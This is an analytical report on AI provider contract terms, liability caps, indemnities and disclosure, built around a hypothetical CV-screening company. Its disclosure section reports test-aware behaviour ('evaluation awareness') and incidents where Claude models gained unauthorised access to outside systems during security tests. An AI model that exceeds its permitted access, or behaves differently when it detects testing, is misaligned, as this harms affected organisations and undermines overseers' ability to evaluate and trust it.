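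If such an agent emails rejections to 300 applicants overnight, a recruiter who reviews them the next morning is too late. Oversight that suits the consequences would require holding the emails until someone approves them. Google's terms come closest to requiring this, because they prohibit customers from automatically bypassing an agent's requests for human confirmation. Customers can carry out this duty if the agent asks for confirmation at the right moments.

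Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, found the same division of responsibility in the terms for coding tools. The study covered 14 contract documents from nine providers or tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers separately sorted the clauses by topic (ownership, responsibility and liability, data, and use or delegation) and discussed unclear cases until they agreed. Providers generally gave users rights in the output but made them responsible for its correctness and legality. Providers differed more in how they used customers' data and divided the cost of legal claims.

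Treude mainly criticizes the contracts for treating an agent's actions as its user's own. This is reasonable when a programmer accepts one suggested line of code, but harder to defend when an agent changes many files in steps that nobody watched. The study also found that these obligations rarely appeared in the product itself, so a programmer might see them only when opening an account.

The sample is small and mixed. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it includes consumer terms, which differ from the contract a software company signs, and for Amazon's tool, it consists of a service level agreement. Treude studied what the contracts provide, not how programmers behave or providers enforce the terms. Section 14 came later and describes oversight more clearly to users, but it doesn't change the allocation of responsibility that Treude found.

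### Whether the rules make the product safer

A usage policy can set a minimum standard before the law does. The AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring software do not start until December 2027, but Anthropic's review and disclosure requirements already apply. These requirements also cover employers that the law does not. For example, a New York employer whose recruiters give little weight to the software's rankings of applicants may fall outside Local Law 144, but it still has to inform applicants if the software runs on Claude.

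AI therapy is a similar case. Illinois prohibits it unless a licensed professional delivers the service, and Nevada and Utah have also banned or strictly regulated it. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the American law firm Baker Donelson, describes these laws as closely aligned with OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. A provider's contract imposes much the same rule on customers in states without such laws.

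Human review is the most useful of these standards, but it takes staff time. If recruiters spent two minutes on each of the 500,000 CVs that the software processes in a year, they would need nearly 16,700 hours, or the work of about ten full-time people across all the employers. Employers could bear that expense, but many buy the software to avoid reading every CV. A recruiter who glances at the list and clicks "approve" may satisfy the employer's procedure without giving applicants any more protection.

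The company is also badly placed to prevent this. It promises the provider that the policy will be followed, but the employer hires, trains and supervises the recruiters. The company can make the software require a named reviewer and display CVs from the bottom of the ranking, but it cannot make the reviewer competent or attentive. Klyman argues more generally that usage policies often give users obligations they are ill-equipped to fulfil. In this case, the promise gives the company a reason to build those features but does not ensure that anyone uses them well.

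Google's ban on clinical use is more honest than selling the model to hospitals with a warning, if Google has not prepared the model for patients. But the need for diagnostic software remains, and a manufacturer can take its product to Anthropic or run a downloaded model. Patients are safer only if the manufacturer finds a more suitable model or drops the product. If it secretly keeps using the Gemini API, it has a reason not to ask Google for help with a medical problem, because asking would reveal the breach. The ban also affects which legal duties Google owes the manufacturer.

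### CV screening and the risk of suspension

The CV-screening company can use any of the three providers' models, as long as it keeps automatic rejection switched off and leaves the decision to a recruiter. If it uses Claude, it must also make sure that applicants learn about the AI. In practice, the employer has to tell them, so the company should supply the wording and require the employer by contract to use it.

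Google's API terms add two conditions. The company must use the paid service if it offers the software to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and it may not build the API into a service that people under 18 are likely to access. Recruiters are adults, but a portal where 16-year-olds apply for apprenticeships could break this second rule if it uses the model.

One employer's breach can affect all the others, because Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend "any portion or all" of the company's access if it reasonably believes that the company or any user is breaking the policy. An employer that found a way to reject low-ranked applicants automatically would give Anthropic grounds to do so. Anthropic could limit the suspension to the part of the service involved, but it does not have to.

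The company could also lose access when nobody has done anything wrong. Anthropic may suspend the service because of an attack on it, a material increase in the cost of providing it, or the loss of a supplier it needs. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, though not necessarily in advance, and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the problem is fixed. It excludes liability for any losses from a suspension. By contrast, before ending the contract over a breach, Anthropic must give the company 30 days to fix it.

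OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Customers can appeal, and OpenAI promises to work on correcting mistakes, but its usage policies set no deadline. Anthropic's suspension clause contains no appeal procedure. A suspended customer could invoke the contract's disputes clause, but the parties then have 45 days to settle informally before either may begin arbitration, and many job vacancies would close in that time.

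Employers would be affected immediately. A recruiter with 600 applications would have no rankings, and the employer would have no contract with Anthropic under which to complain. If the company switched automatically to another provider's model, the software would keep running, but applicants for the same job could receive scores from two models that use the scale differently, and the company might not have tested the second one for bias.

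For a short suspension, the safest fallback is to show the CVs unranked and let recruiters read them. The company should tell employers this could happen when they buy the software, so they can plan for the extra staff time. It should also be able to cut off a single employer's access itself. If it finds and stops a breach quickly, it has a much stronger case for asking the provider not to suspend the other employers.

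## Warranties, liability caps and indemnities

When a fault in the model costs a downstream firm money, the contract largely determines how much of the loss the provider must bear. A *warranty* is an enforceable promise about the quality of a service. A *liability cap* limits what one side can recover from the other, and an *indemnity* shifts the cost of third-party claims from one side to the other. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms, the CV-screening company gets almost no promises about quality, can normally recover no more than a year's fees, and is indemnified only against intellectual property claims.

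The clauses discussed here come from Anthropic's terms of 17 June 2025 and OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025. OpenAI's January 2026 version has the same exclusion of indirect losses, and ConductAtlas reports that it also has a twelve-month cap and an intellectual property indemnity. ConductAtlas's summary does not mention the indemnity that customers give OpenAI, but that clause is probably still there, because it was in OpenAI's *Business terms* of November 2023 and OpenAI kept it when it rewrote the agreement in May 2025.

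### What the provider promises

Anthropic supplies Claude "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or error-free. It warrants only that it has authority to enter into the contract and that doing so will not break its own corporate rules. The terms also exclude *implied warranties*, which are promises the law adds to some contracts unless the parties agree otherwise. One of these is that a product suits a particular purpose the seller knew about. Anthropic knows that customers use Claude to rank job applicants, because its usage policy sets conditions for that use. Without the exclusion, the CV-screening company could try to argue that Anthropic had promised a model fit for ranking applicants.

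OpenAI's only promise about quality is that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. It otherwise provides them "as is". To rely on this promise, a deployer has to show that the service departed materially from a specific statement in the documentation. It would have a good case if the documentation stated that a version name always refers to the same model and OpenAI had swapped the model. If the model scored women's CVs lower than men's, however, the deployer's case would be poor, because technical documentation for an API is unlikely to include a promise about fairness.

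The result could change if a system card counted as documentation, which the May 2025 wording leaves open. Customers might then be able to enforce an error rate stated in the card. That would help customers who had already bought the service but also give OpenAI a reason to publish fewer figures.

OpenAI also gives no assurance that it will correct defects. Under the AI Act, the CV-screening company will have to correct, withdraw or disable software that breaks the rules, but if the fault is in the model, the company cannot make OpenAI repair it. It can work around the problem, change models or switch off the ranking.

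xAI offers slightly more in its April 2025 agreement. It promises that its services will substantially match both the documentation and the description in the order form. If they don't, xAI must make commercially reasonable efforts to fix the error or find a workaround. If xAI decides that this is impracticable, the customer may leave and get back the fees it has prepaid for services it has not received. The customer has no other remedy for breach of this warranty, so it gives up damages in exchange for a chance of a repair. The order form could still be valuable. A buyer that persuaded xAI to write into it a maximum gap between the scores of men and women would have a promise about fairness, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms contain.

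Even a customer who can show that the provider broke a promise can expect a second defence, based on the customer's own duty to check outputs. OpenAI makes customers "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for checking their accuracy, and Anthropic also leaves it to customers to evaluate outputs before using them. In a dispute, either provider would argue that the company should have noticed the bias before any recruiter saw the rankings. That argument is fair if ordinary tests would have revealed the bias, but much less fair if only the provider could have found it.

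### Which losses count

Both contracts exclude *indirect* or *consequential* losses. A direct loss follows naturally from the breach, such as money paid for a service that did not work. An indirect loss depends more on the customer's own circumstances, such as income lost when an employer cancels its subscription to the CV software. The boundary is often uncertain, so providers list specific excluded losses. Anthropic lists lost profits, contracts, revenue, goodwill and data, and the cost of substitute services. OpenAI's list is shorter but also includes lost profits.

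The *cap* then limits any remaining liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, here $120,000. OpenAI counts back from the event that caused the liability, so a customer whose model failed after two months at $10,000 a month could recover no more than $20,000. Anthropic does not specify which date to count back from. The cap covers all claims together, so a second failure does not raise the limit.

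Fees depend on how much text the model processes, which has little to do with how much harm it can cause. At 500,000 CVs a year, the company pays 24 cents per CV, and the provider's maximum liability normally works out to the same amount per applicant. If the company switched to a model at half the price, the liability cap would fall to $60,000, but a wrongly rejected applicant would lose just as much.

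The exceptions differ considerably between the two contracts.

| Situation | Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnities | No cap, and no exclusion of indirect loss | No cap |
| Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No exception | No cap, and no exclusion of indirect loss |
| Breach of confidentiality | No exception | Indirect loss recoverable, up to the cap |
| Provider's breach of its security measures | No exception | Indirect loss recoverable, up to the cap |
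| Customer's breach of the restrictions on use | No exception | OpenAI can recover indirect loss, up to the cap |

If OpenAI's poor security exposed the CVs, the company could therefore claim for losing employers as customers, but only up to $120,000. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, so the company may lose this protection if an engineer switches the software to a preview model because it ranks CVs slightly better.

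The caps apply to both sides but favor the provider. A customer's claims against its provider will usually be for poor service, and these are capped. The provider's largest claims against its customer are likely to come under the customer's indemnity, which neither contract caps.

OpenAI's terms for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, also lift the liability cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. A private hospital that accepts the May 2025 standard terms does not get these exceptions. They would not help the CV-screening company, whose software is far more likely to deprive someone of a job than to injure anyone.

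### Indemnities in both directions

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all indemnify customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property. Anthropic's indemnity covers paid use of Claude, including claims about its training data and outputs. OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 extend its indemnity to outputs, while xAI excludes claims that arise from outputs.

None of these indemnities covers discrimination, physical injury or financial losses from relying on a wrong answer. They can be valuable to an advertising agency that publishes generated pictures. They are less useful to the CV-screening company because they protect mainly against copyright claims, and a ranked list of 600 applicants is unlikely to infringe anyone's copyright.

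Anthropic's indemnity does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from combining Claude with someone else's technology. OpenAI's exclusion for outputs is broader, because it applies wherever the customer combined the output with products from elsewhere. The CV software always combines them, so a literal reading would leave the company with very little cover for outputs.

A copyright dispute between OpenAI and a publisher could also create a safety problem. If OpenAI thinks an infringement claim against its service is likely, it may replace or modify the service, and customers must promptly follow its instructions. The CV-screening company could then have to switch to a model it had not tested for bias.

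OpenAI's customers must in turn indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to use that breaks the agreement, customer content, or the customer's own application. The application clause applies even if the customer did nothing wrong, so the company that built the CV software would have to indemnify OpenAI against any outsider's claim related to that software. xAI's clause is at least as broad, covering any claim from an end user and any claim related to the customer's product.

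Anthropic's clause is narrower. The customer must indemnify Anthropic against claims related to inputs or other data that the customer or its users provide. The indemnity also covers claims related to use that violates the usage policy, the service-specific terms or restrictions on activities such as reverse engineering. Building an application on Claude does not by itself trigger the indemnity.

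Under both contracts, the party that gives the indemnity also runs the defence. The CV-screening company might therefore have to hire lawyers for the provider and defend a model whose training and testing it knows little about. However, a provider that seeks the indemnity has to cooperate reasonably, so the company could ask for the provider's bias tests on the ground that it needs them for the defence. The cooperation clause would not have supported the same request before the lawsuit.

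### A $3.4 million loss

Suppose rejected applicants prove that the software ranked people of their ethnic background below others with equal qualifications. The company has to pay them $3 million and spends another $400,000 rebuilding its product around a different model, a total loss of $3.4 million before its own legal fees. It has paid the provider $120,000 over the past year.

The provider's indemnity pays nothing under either contract, so the company has to bring a claim of its own. It would struggle to find a promise that Anthropic broke. The best candidate is probably clause D.1, in which Anthropic promises to comply with the laws that apply to providing its services. The company would have to identify such a law, prove that Anthropic broke it and show that this caused the biased rankings. It could also sue in negligence, because the terms limit liability for negligence but do not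 exclude it. However, courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss.

To succeed against OpenAI, the company would have to prove that the service did not match its documentation and that the mismatch caused the bias. Proof that the rankings were unfair would not be enough. The company would have a stronger case if OpenAI had changed a model that the documentation described as fixed, and the company's logs showed that the gap in rankings between ethnic groups appeared that day.

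The company then has to show how much of its loss was direct. Either provider would argue that compensation to applicants resulted from the way the company used the model. Anthropic's exclusion of substitute services would also rule out at least part of the rebuilding cost. If the provider won on both the compensation and the rebuilding cost, the company could claim only the value of the faulty service, which is at most $30,000 for three months of biased rankings. If the company won on everything, it would recover $120,000, or about 3.5% of its loss, and bear the other $3.28 million.

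The only way to recover a larger sum under either text is through OpenAI's exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If OpenAI's own tests had revealed the bias and it released the new version without telling anyone, the company could argue that neither the cap nor the exclusion applied, which would make the whole $3.4 million recoverable in principle. However, the evidence would be in OpenAI's internal records, and arbitration, which both providers require, usually gives a claimant less access to such records than an American court would. The company would also still have to prove a breach or some other legal wrong, because the exception only removes limits. OpenAI separately disclaims responsibility for customer content, which includes outputs.

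The applicants might also sue the model provider. Suppose a court orders the provider to pay $1 million of the $3 million, and the provider has spent $500,000 on its defence. Under OpenAI's contract, the company has to reimburse the full $1.5 million because the claim relates to the company's application. With its own $2 million share and the cost of rebuilding, the company now pays $3.9 million in total, which is $500,000 more than if the applicants had not sued OpenAI. The clause does not reduce the reimbursement for bias that came from the model itself, though an arbitrator might hesitate to make a customer pay for OpenAI's own wrongdoing.

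In 2023, OpenAI exempted indemnities from both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses. The May 2025 agreement exempts them only from the cap, so the company could argue that it need not cover an applicant's indirect losses. This argument is weak because the indemnity expressly includes damages payable to third parties.

Under Anthropic's contract, the company would normally pay only its own $2 million and the $400,000. Anthropic might reply that the CVs are inputs, and that a dispute over how Claude ranked them is "related to" those inputs. But the clause more naturally covers claims about the data themselves, such as an applicant's complaint that the company had no right to submit a CV. Anthropic would have a better argument if recruiters employed by the company's customers had rejected people without the human review that Anthropic's usage policy requires. The company's costs could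 then rise to $3.9 million.

Even then, the company could respond that Anthropic cannot claim the indemnity to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own violation of law. A court that orders Anthropic to pay for discrimination has presumably found such a violation. The indemnity that customers give OpenAI has no such exception.

| | Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
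| Provider's indemnity for the discrimination claim | $0 | $0 |
| Most the company can recover for an ordinary breach | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Most it can recover for gross negligence | $120,000, unless the law overrides the cap | The whole loss |
| Company's cost if applicants sue only the company | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Company's cost if a court also orders the provider to pay | $2.4 million, or up to $3.9 million if its indemnity applies | $3.9 million |

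The last two rows give figures before any recovery from the provider. All the figures depend on an arbitrator applying the clauses as written, which is not certain under every governing law.

### How common these clauses are

In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, American law professors Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI products. They combined the investment firm a16z's list of the 50 most visited AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. Research assistants downloaded the terms, and any documents they incorporated, between January and May 2025. At least two assistants read each set and recorded which kinds of clause it contained, and the professors reviewed the coding and settled differences.

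| Clause | Products out of 86 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 | 97.7% |
| Excludes categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Makes the user indemnify the provider | 75 | 87.2% |
| Excludes negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Caps or fixes damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Indemnifies the user if outputs infringe copyright | 2 | 2.3% |

Newman and Sawicki's 84.9% figure for negligence counts any clause that purports to protect the provider from negligence claims, from a general disclaimer of all liability to a statement that users use the service at their own risk. They cite Claude's consumer terms as an example of the milder wording. A court could well treat the two differently, so the figure measures how many providers try to avoid negligence claims, not how many would succeed.

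The study also left out the kinds of contract that many downstream firms sign. Newman and Sawicki removed five cloud services, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because these raised different copyright questions. They also removed four enterprise products whose makers rely heavily on private agreements. The results therefore mostly describe the terms that ordinary users accept on a website.

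Among the consumer products, only Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot promised to indemnify users for infringing outputs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both promise this to their API customers. Business contracts also have higher liability caps. Of the 72 consumer products that limited damages, seven used a fixed sum of $50 to $500, 24 used the amount the user had paid, and most of the others combined the two methods. Adobe Firefly, for example, caps damages at $100 or three months' fees, whichever is greater. A company that moves from a consumer account to an API contract therefore gains some copyright protection and a larger cap, but faces much the same disclaimers and exclusions.

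### Passing the risk to the next firm

A downstream firm that cannot recover a loss from its model provider will try to avoid liability for that loss to its own customers. Dust's undated *Foundation Model Supplementary Terms* are an example. Dust gives businesses access to models from providers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google. It accepts no liability for changes those providers make and does not guarantee that the changes won't affect its own service. It also disclaims all warranties about the accuracy of outputs. Customers use the outputs at their sole risk, must check them independently and must follow the model providers' policies.

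If the CV-screening company copied these terms, employers could end up bearing much of the $3.4 million, even though they would be further from the model than the company is and less able to find out what had gone wrong. An employer might learn that a provider had changed the model only when its applicants began to complain, and under Dust's wording it would have no claim against the CV-screening company.

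Dust also specifies that nothing it tells a customer, orally or in writing, adds to the warranties in its terms. Suppose an employer asks the CV-screening company whether its software treats older applicants fairly, and a salesperson replies that it passed every test. If the company's terms included a clause like Dust's, the employer could not easily enforce that answer as a promise. The company could still share useful test results, but the employer would have to decide how much to rely on them.

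Some providers require downstream firms to pass on their terms. xAI, for example, requires its customers to have terms with their end users that are substantially consistent with its own agreement and protect both xAI and the customer at least as well as that agreement does. Read literally, this requirement could prevent the CV-screening company from giving employers a stronger warranty than xAI gave it, even if it had tested the software thoroughly.

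A large employer may refuse to accept any of this and insist that the company pay for discrimination claims in full. The company would then have unlimited liability to its customer but only a $120,000 claim against its supplier. The company also cannot use a disclaimer to escape its duties under the AI Act, such as the duty to state how accurate the software is.

### Who should bear the loss

Providers have good reasons to limit their liability, the most obvious being the cost of covering customers' losses. If one customer in 100 lost $3.4 million each year and the provider covered it, the average cost would be $34,000 per customer, equal to 28% of the CV-screening company's bill. At one in 1,000, it would be about 3%. Providers have little experience from which to estimate the true rate, and many losses could occur at once, since a single biased model version could lead to claims from hundreds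 of recruitment companies in the same month.

The provider also does not know what each customer will do with the model. One customer may use it to write birthday verses and another to rank job applicants, at the same price per word. A provider that covered every loss would have to charge low-risk customers for the risks created by others, or inspect each customer's product and set a separate price.

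The CV-screening company also controls the design of its application, and if it could recover every loss from the provider, it would have less reason to test the software before selling it. Newman and Sawicki accept this reasoning for negotiated contracts. A bookseller can sensibly demand an indemnity from a publisher, because the publisher is better placed to know whether a novel copies someone else's. But they object when online terms make users pay for matters much more within the provider's control.

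The same objection applies to business contracts. A company that chose a foolish threshold should bear the loss, but if a model update introduced a bias that the provider had seen in its own tests, the argument from control favours the customer. The standard clauses mostly treat these cases alike. In both, Anthropic's cap is $120,000 and OpenAI's indemnity for customer applications applies.

Suppliers can also accept large risks when they control the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose their models' training data, put no cap on their copyright indemnities. A customer contract filed by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, indemnifies the customer against claims over security incidents, privacy and intellectual property. Copyright claims are easier to price than discrimination claims because they depend less on what each customer builds. But a provider that already knows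 about a serious defect does not have to price an unknown risk, and it can fix the defect or warn its customers.

The cap weakens the provider's financial reason to look for defects. Suppose a bias would cost 50 similar companies $3.4 million each, or $170 million in total. With a cap of $120,000 per customer, the provider would owe them at most $6 million for an ordinary breach. Testing that cost $10 million and prevented the whole loss would save $160 million overall, but the provider's liability under these contracts would not be enough to justify paying for it.

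A liability cap can discourage disclosure, because a provider that announces a weakness can lose sales immediately, while one that stays silent usually risks no more than a year's fees per customer. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence encourages disclosure, because deliberately hiding a known bias could remove the cap. But a provider that thought only about liability might then prefer not to test for bias, since a bad result on file could be used against it. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, so they create neither incentive.

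Besides their contracts, providers face pressure from competitors and regulators, and injured people can bring claims against them. Reputation puts the most pressure on providers when customers can see a defect and trace it to the model, but biased rankings can go unnoticed for months, and the company using the model may blame its own software. Arbitration makes defects harder to discover because it normally takes place in private, so other companies that use a biased model miss the warning a public judgment would give them. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 47 of the 86 products, and 13 products required confidential proceedings.

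It is hard to tell how much these incentives matter in practice. Newman and Sawicki recorded what the terms contain but did not measure whether providers with lower caps test or disclose less, so this part of the case rests on economic reasoning. The customer's size also matters, because a company of 40 people may be unable to pay $3.28 million. If it goes bankrupt, the applicants may not receive their compensation, and its indemnity will be worth little to the provider.

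On balance, the case for a liability cap is convincing for mistakes in the customer's application but weak for defects that the provider knew about and did not disclose. A contract could set a much higher cap for those undisclosed defects. OpenAI's copyright indemnity for outputs already depends on the customer's conduct, since it does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This gives customers a reason to leave those features on. A provider could offer similar protection against discrimination claims to recruitment companies that ran an agreed set of bias tests before each new version went live.

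## What providers tell their customers about capabilities and risks

The CV-screening company's claim would be strongest if the provider knew about a defect and didn't disclose it. But the main terms of Anthropic (June 2025) and OpenAI (May 2025) do not require them to report safety defects, incidents or test results to customers. Most of what customers learn comes from documents that providers publish voluntarily, such as system cards. Either company could shorten these or stop publishing them without breaking its contract.

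### What the contracts require providers to report

Providers must notify customers of some changes to their contract or service. Anthropic must announce changes to its terms, give 30 days' notice before ending the contract without cause, and make reasonable efforts to notify a customer of a suspension. OpenAI must email customers when an update materially reduces what its service can do. It probably wouldn't have to email them about a new version that ranked women's CVs lower than men's, because the service would still have all its functions.

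Data protection law adds a duty to report breaches of personal data. That duty would cover the theft of the CVs but not an unfair ranking, because nobody has lost or leaked any data in that case.

Customers, by contrast, must tell providers about problems. The company must promptly inform Anthropic if it believes someone has compromised or attacked its account, and it must tell OpenAI about unauthorised access. It must also answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about how it uses Claude. But Anthropic can decline to answer if the company asks whether Claude has ever ranked German CVs in a bias test.

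Anthropic makes a general promise to comply with the law, so if a law requires it to give customers certain documentation, withholding that documentation would also break the contract. None of the clauses that ConductAtlas quotes from OpenAI's January 2026 agreement creates a duty to report safety problems, though other clauses may.

### What customers learn about security

Customers are entitled to much more information about security. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer can ask in writing once a year for the latest independent audit reports on the design and effectiveness of OpenAI's security controls. The customer must keep the reports confidential. OpenAI gives US government customers the same right.

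OpenAI also commits to a published set of security measures, and a customer may end its agreement if OpenAI materially weakens them. Under the standard agreement, the customer must give notice within five business days of the update, even if it doesn't know about the change. For government customers, the five days start when they become aware of it.

Anthropic provides audit reports through its online Trust & Compliance Center. They include SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Anthropic's Commercial Terms do not mention these reports, so customers who rely on them depend on a voluntary practice.

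The reports can help the CV-screening company show employers that applicants' data are secure, but they are not evidence that the rankings are fair. One reason is that the same security controls protect all customers, so one audit is useful to everyone, whereas a model's fairness depends on how each customer uses it. Still, some facts about a model are the same for every customer, such as the languages in which the provider tested it for bias. A provider could supply these facts once a year on the same confidential terms.

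### What a system card contains

A system card usually describes a model's abilities and its scores on standard tests. It also reports how often the model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards, and whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Many cards include results from tests for social bias and a general description of the training data. The provider decides which tests to run and which results to publish.

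This gives the CV-screening company a starting point. A poor result on a general bias test is a useful warning, but a good result or a broad description of the data doesn't show how the model handles German CVs or applicants with vocational qualifications. The provider normally publishes the card when it releases the model, so unless it updates the card, the card won't cover a trick that applicants discover six months later.

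Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a narrower subject, the risk of catastrophic harm, in far more depth. It devotes more than 60 pages to *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That chapter covers hidden capabilities, monitoring of Anthropic's own use of its models, and the limits of the analysis. None of its headings mentions hiring, languages or unequal treatment of people.

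However, Anthropic acknowledges that *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes. A company that read only about bias would miss this limitation, which could affect its own bias test. If the model could tell the company's invented CVs from real ones, its behaviour in the test might not predict how it would rank real applicants.

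| Information need | Typical system card | Misalignment chapter of Anthropic's report | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limits | General weaknesses | Weaknesses in Anthropic's tests and monitoring | Weaknesses that affect rankings of applicants |
| Test results | Scores on standard tests | Evidence about misalignment | Error rates by group and language on comparable tasks |
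| Data provenance | Broad types of source | Training processes as a possible cause of misalignment | Which applicants the data represent poorly |
| Notice of incidents | Only what the provider knew at publication | Evidence up to the date of the report | Prompt warnings about problems at other customers |

Providers sometimes report incidents separately and in detail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

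Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and described them publicly on 30 July. The scan missed the fourth, a January incident that was found in August while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It notified everyone affected and published its assessment on 9 September.

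This disclosure goes beyond what the contract requires. It also shows that even a provider willing to report incidents has to find them first, and that preparing evidence for outsiders can help it do so. But Anthropic was investigating its own tests and had the transcripts. It would find a biased ranking in a customer's product much harder to recognise, and if another recruitment company reported one, Anthropic's terms would not require it to warn the CV-screening company.

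### Model cards for open-weight models

If the company ran a downloaded model instead, it would usually depend on a model card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the cards of the 500 models that were most downloaded as of 11 January 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They searched the cards for safety-related keywords and recorded whether each model had a usage policy and a licence.

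Nearly all the models (498) had a card, but only 376 had fields about safety. Information security was the most common safety topic, with keywords in the documentation of 288 models. Keywords about harmful bias or homogenisation appeared for only 183, so a recruitment company choosing among the models would find no such keywords for almost two-thirds of them.

A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation. The developer mattered much more. Meta's and Google's documentation generally used more safety terms, while documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to have few.

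Keyword counts are a crude measure. They would include a card that says "we did not test for bias", even though it reports no test result, and might miss a useful result described in unusual terms. Chae and colleagues' criticism of the cards' content is more persuasive. They found that cards often included the warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone had tested it, what had gone wrong or under which conditions its safeguards failed. The CV-screening company could not design a test from such a warning.

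They also found that developers rarely disclose in a standard form which other models influenced theirs. Developers often train a new model on text or ratings from an older one. If the older model preferred CVs written in polished business English, the new one might have learned the same preference, and the company would have no reason to look up the older model's known weaknesses. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would disclose these influences and reproducible safety tests.

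### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. Researchers score companies on 100 indicators covering how they build a flagship model, its properties and what happens after release. They scored 13 companies for the 2025 edition, published that December. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

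The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in the previous edition to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies. The differences between companies are clearer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points, but xAI and Midjourney only 14 each.

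They found companies most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use models after release and with what effects. The last gap is particularly relevant to a downstream firm. If providers published what they knew about how their models were used in recruitment and what problems occurred, the CV-screening company could check its own software for the same faults instead of having to discover them itself.

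Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four companies in its sample that sell only to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosures about how they built their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to both consumers and businesses. The gap could mean that business customers ask for information and get it. However, four companies are a small sample, and less famous providers may also publish more because they need to win customers' trust.

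Developers that release their model weights tend to disclose more than those that don't, but not all do. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes DeepSeek and Meta, which had both released weights, as quite opaque.

The index is limited as a buyer's guide because it gives credit for disclosing a result even if the result is bad, and it does not cover what a provider tells a large customer in private. The models it scored, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are no longer their makers' newest. A low score is a reason for the CV-screening company to ask more questions before buying, but a high score does not mean a model is suitable for ranking applicants.

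### Whether customers can rely on information sharing

In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, some people argued that it should regulate only firms at the end of the supply chain. Those firms would have to meet safety standards, so they would buy only from model providers that gave them enough information and guarantees. This would put market pressure on providers to supply both.

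The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, challenged this argument in *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023). It examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI, all of which supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties and excluded most types of damages. Anthropic's terms at the time required business customers to indemnify it against essentially any claim related to their access, even if the customers had followed the rules. The institute concluded that small firms probably lacked the bargaining power to change such terms and could not investigate the risks well enough themselves.

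Some of this is out of date. Anthropic's indemnity is now narrower, OpenAI promises that its services will materially match their documentation, and both protect API customers against some copyright claims. But neither provider's main terms promise the CV-screening company an error rate, a warning about a known bias or a report of an incident. The central finding that enforceable assurances are lacking therefore still largely holds for safety.

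However, the institute's evidence does not fully support its conclusion about information. Contract terms show what a customer can demand, but a provider can refuse to guarantee its model's accuracy and still publish hundreds of pages about the model's weaknesses. The transparency scores are better evidence of how much information customers actually receive, and they show that voluntary disclosure varies enormously between companies.

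The argument about market pressure is also hard to test, because the AI Act's duties for hiring software have not started. Recruitment companies do not yet face the pressure that was supposed to make them demand better information, though it may grow as December 2027 approaches. A company of 40 people can ask for test results, but it can take its $120,000 elsewhere only if another suitable provider offers more information. Lawmakers also gave model providers documentation duties, rather than relying on the market alone.

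Information can also fail to reach deployers who buy through an intermediary. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) studied an American emergency call centre whose software translated text messages from 55 languages. The supplier advertised that it used Microsoft's Azure service to translate them. When two of the researchers visited in September 2025, the centre's staff had received no evaluation data from the supplier and, by their account, had no access to Microsoft's underlying model or training data.

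The researchers learned that the system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, although Arabic speakers rarely text in it. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers texted in the Latin alphabet. Press coverage had not listed the supported languages, so the researchers had to get the list from the call centre.

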